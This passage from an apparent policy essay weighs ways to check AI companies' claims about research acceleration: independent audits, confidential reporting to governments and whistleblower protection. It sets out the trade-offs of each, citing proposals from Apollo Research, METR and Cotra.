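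Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report on them publicly. Cotra thinks talk of verification is premature and that evaluators should work more like scientists, looking for evidence on open questions. An audit of research acceleration could do some of both. The claim "less than double" can be tested once the company has named the measure and the baseline, but an auditor who tests only that claim might miss the more important trend.

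The most serious objection to audits is that a company that can refuse access can also pick a friendly auditor. Cotra's answer is to publish the evidence and methods so that other scientists can spot a weak investigation. That helps less when the company can redact the evidence, and only a legal right of access would stop it from choosing a friendly auditor. Auditors would also need a limit on how long a company can delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security hole, but a research acceleration figure contains nothing to fix.

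Companies could instead report confidentially to governments. In its March 2025 comments on the US government's AI plans, METR recommended measuring how far the leading developers had automated their research. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a later METR proposal that would let companies share the most sensitive information only with officials, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. Governments would have to hire people who could understand the reports and keep spies from getting them.

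Confidentiality would address much of the trade-secret objection, but the public would have to trust officials instead of companies. Officials have interests of their own, particularly if the government is a customer or a shareholder. A company that fears a state takeover would have more reason to understate its progress in a confidential report to officials than in any other report. METR also acknowledges that disclosure rules could discourage companies from looking for risks.

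The fourth proposal, stronger protection for whistleblowers, is probably the cheapest for governments. Companies would lose some control over their secrets, and they might respond by telling fewer employees how fast research is going. A bigger problem is that such laws usually protect people who report a crime or a serious danger, and a misleadingly low figure for research acceleration may be neither. Legislators could extend the protection to employees who report false statements about a fixed list of measures. They could also name the outside evaluators employees may speak to, which would avoid some disputes like the one at OpenAI. This protection would work best if companies had to publish numbers, because an employee can show that a number is wrong much more easily than that a vague statement is misleading.
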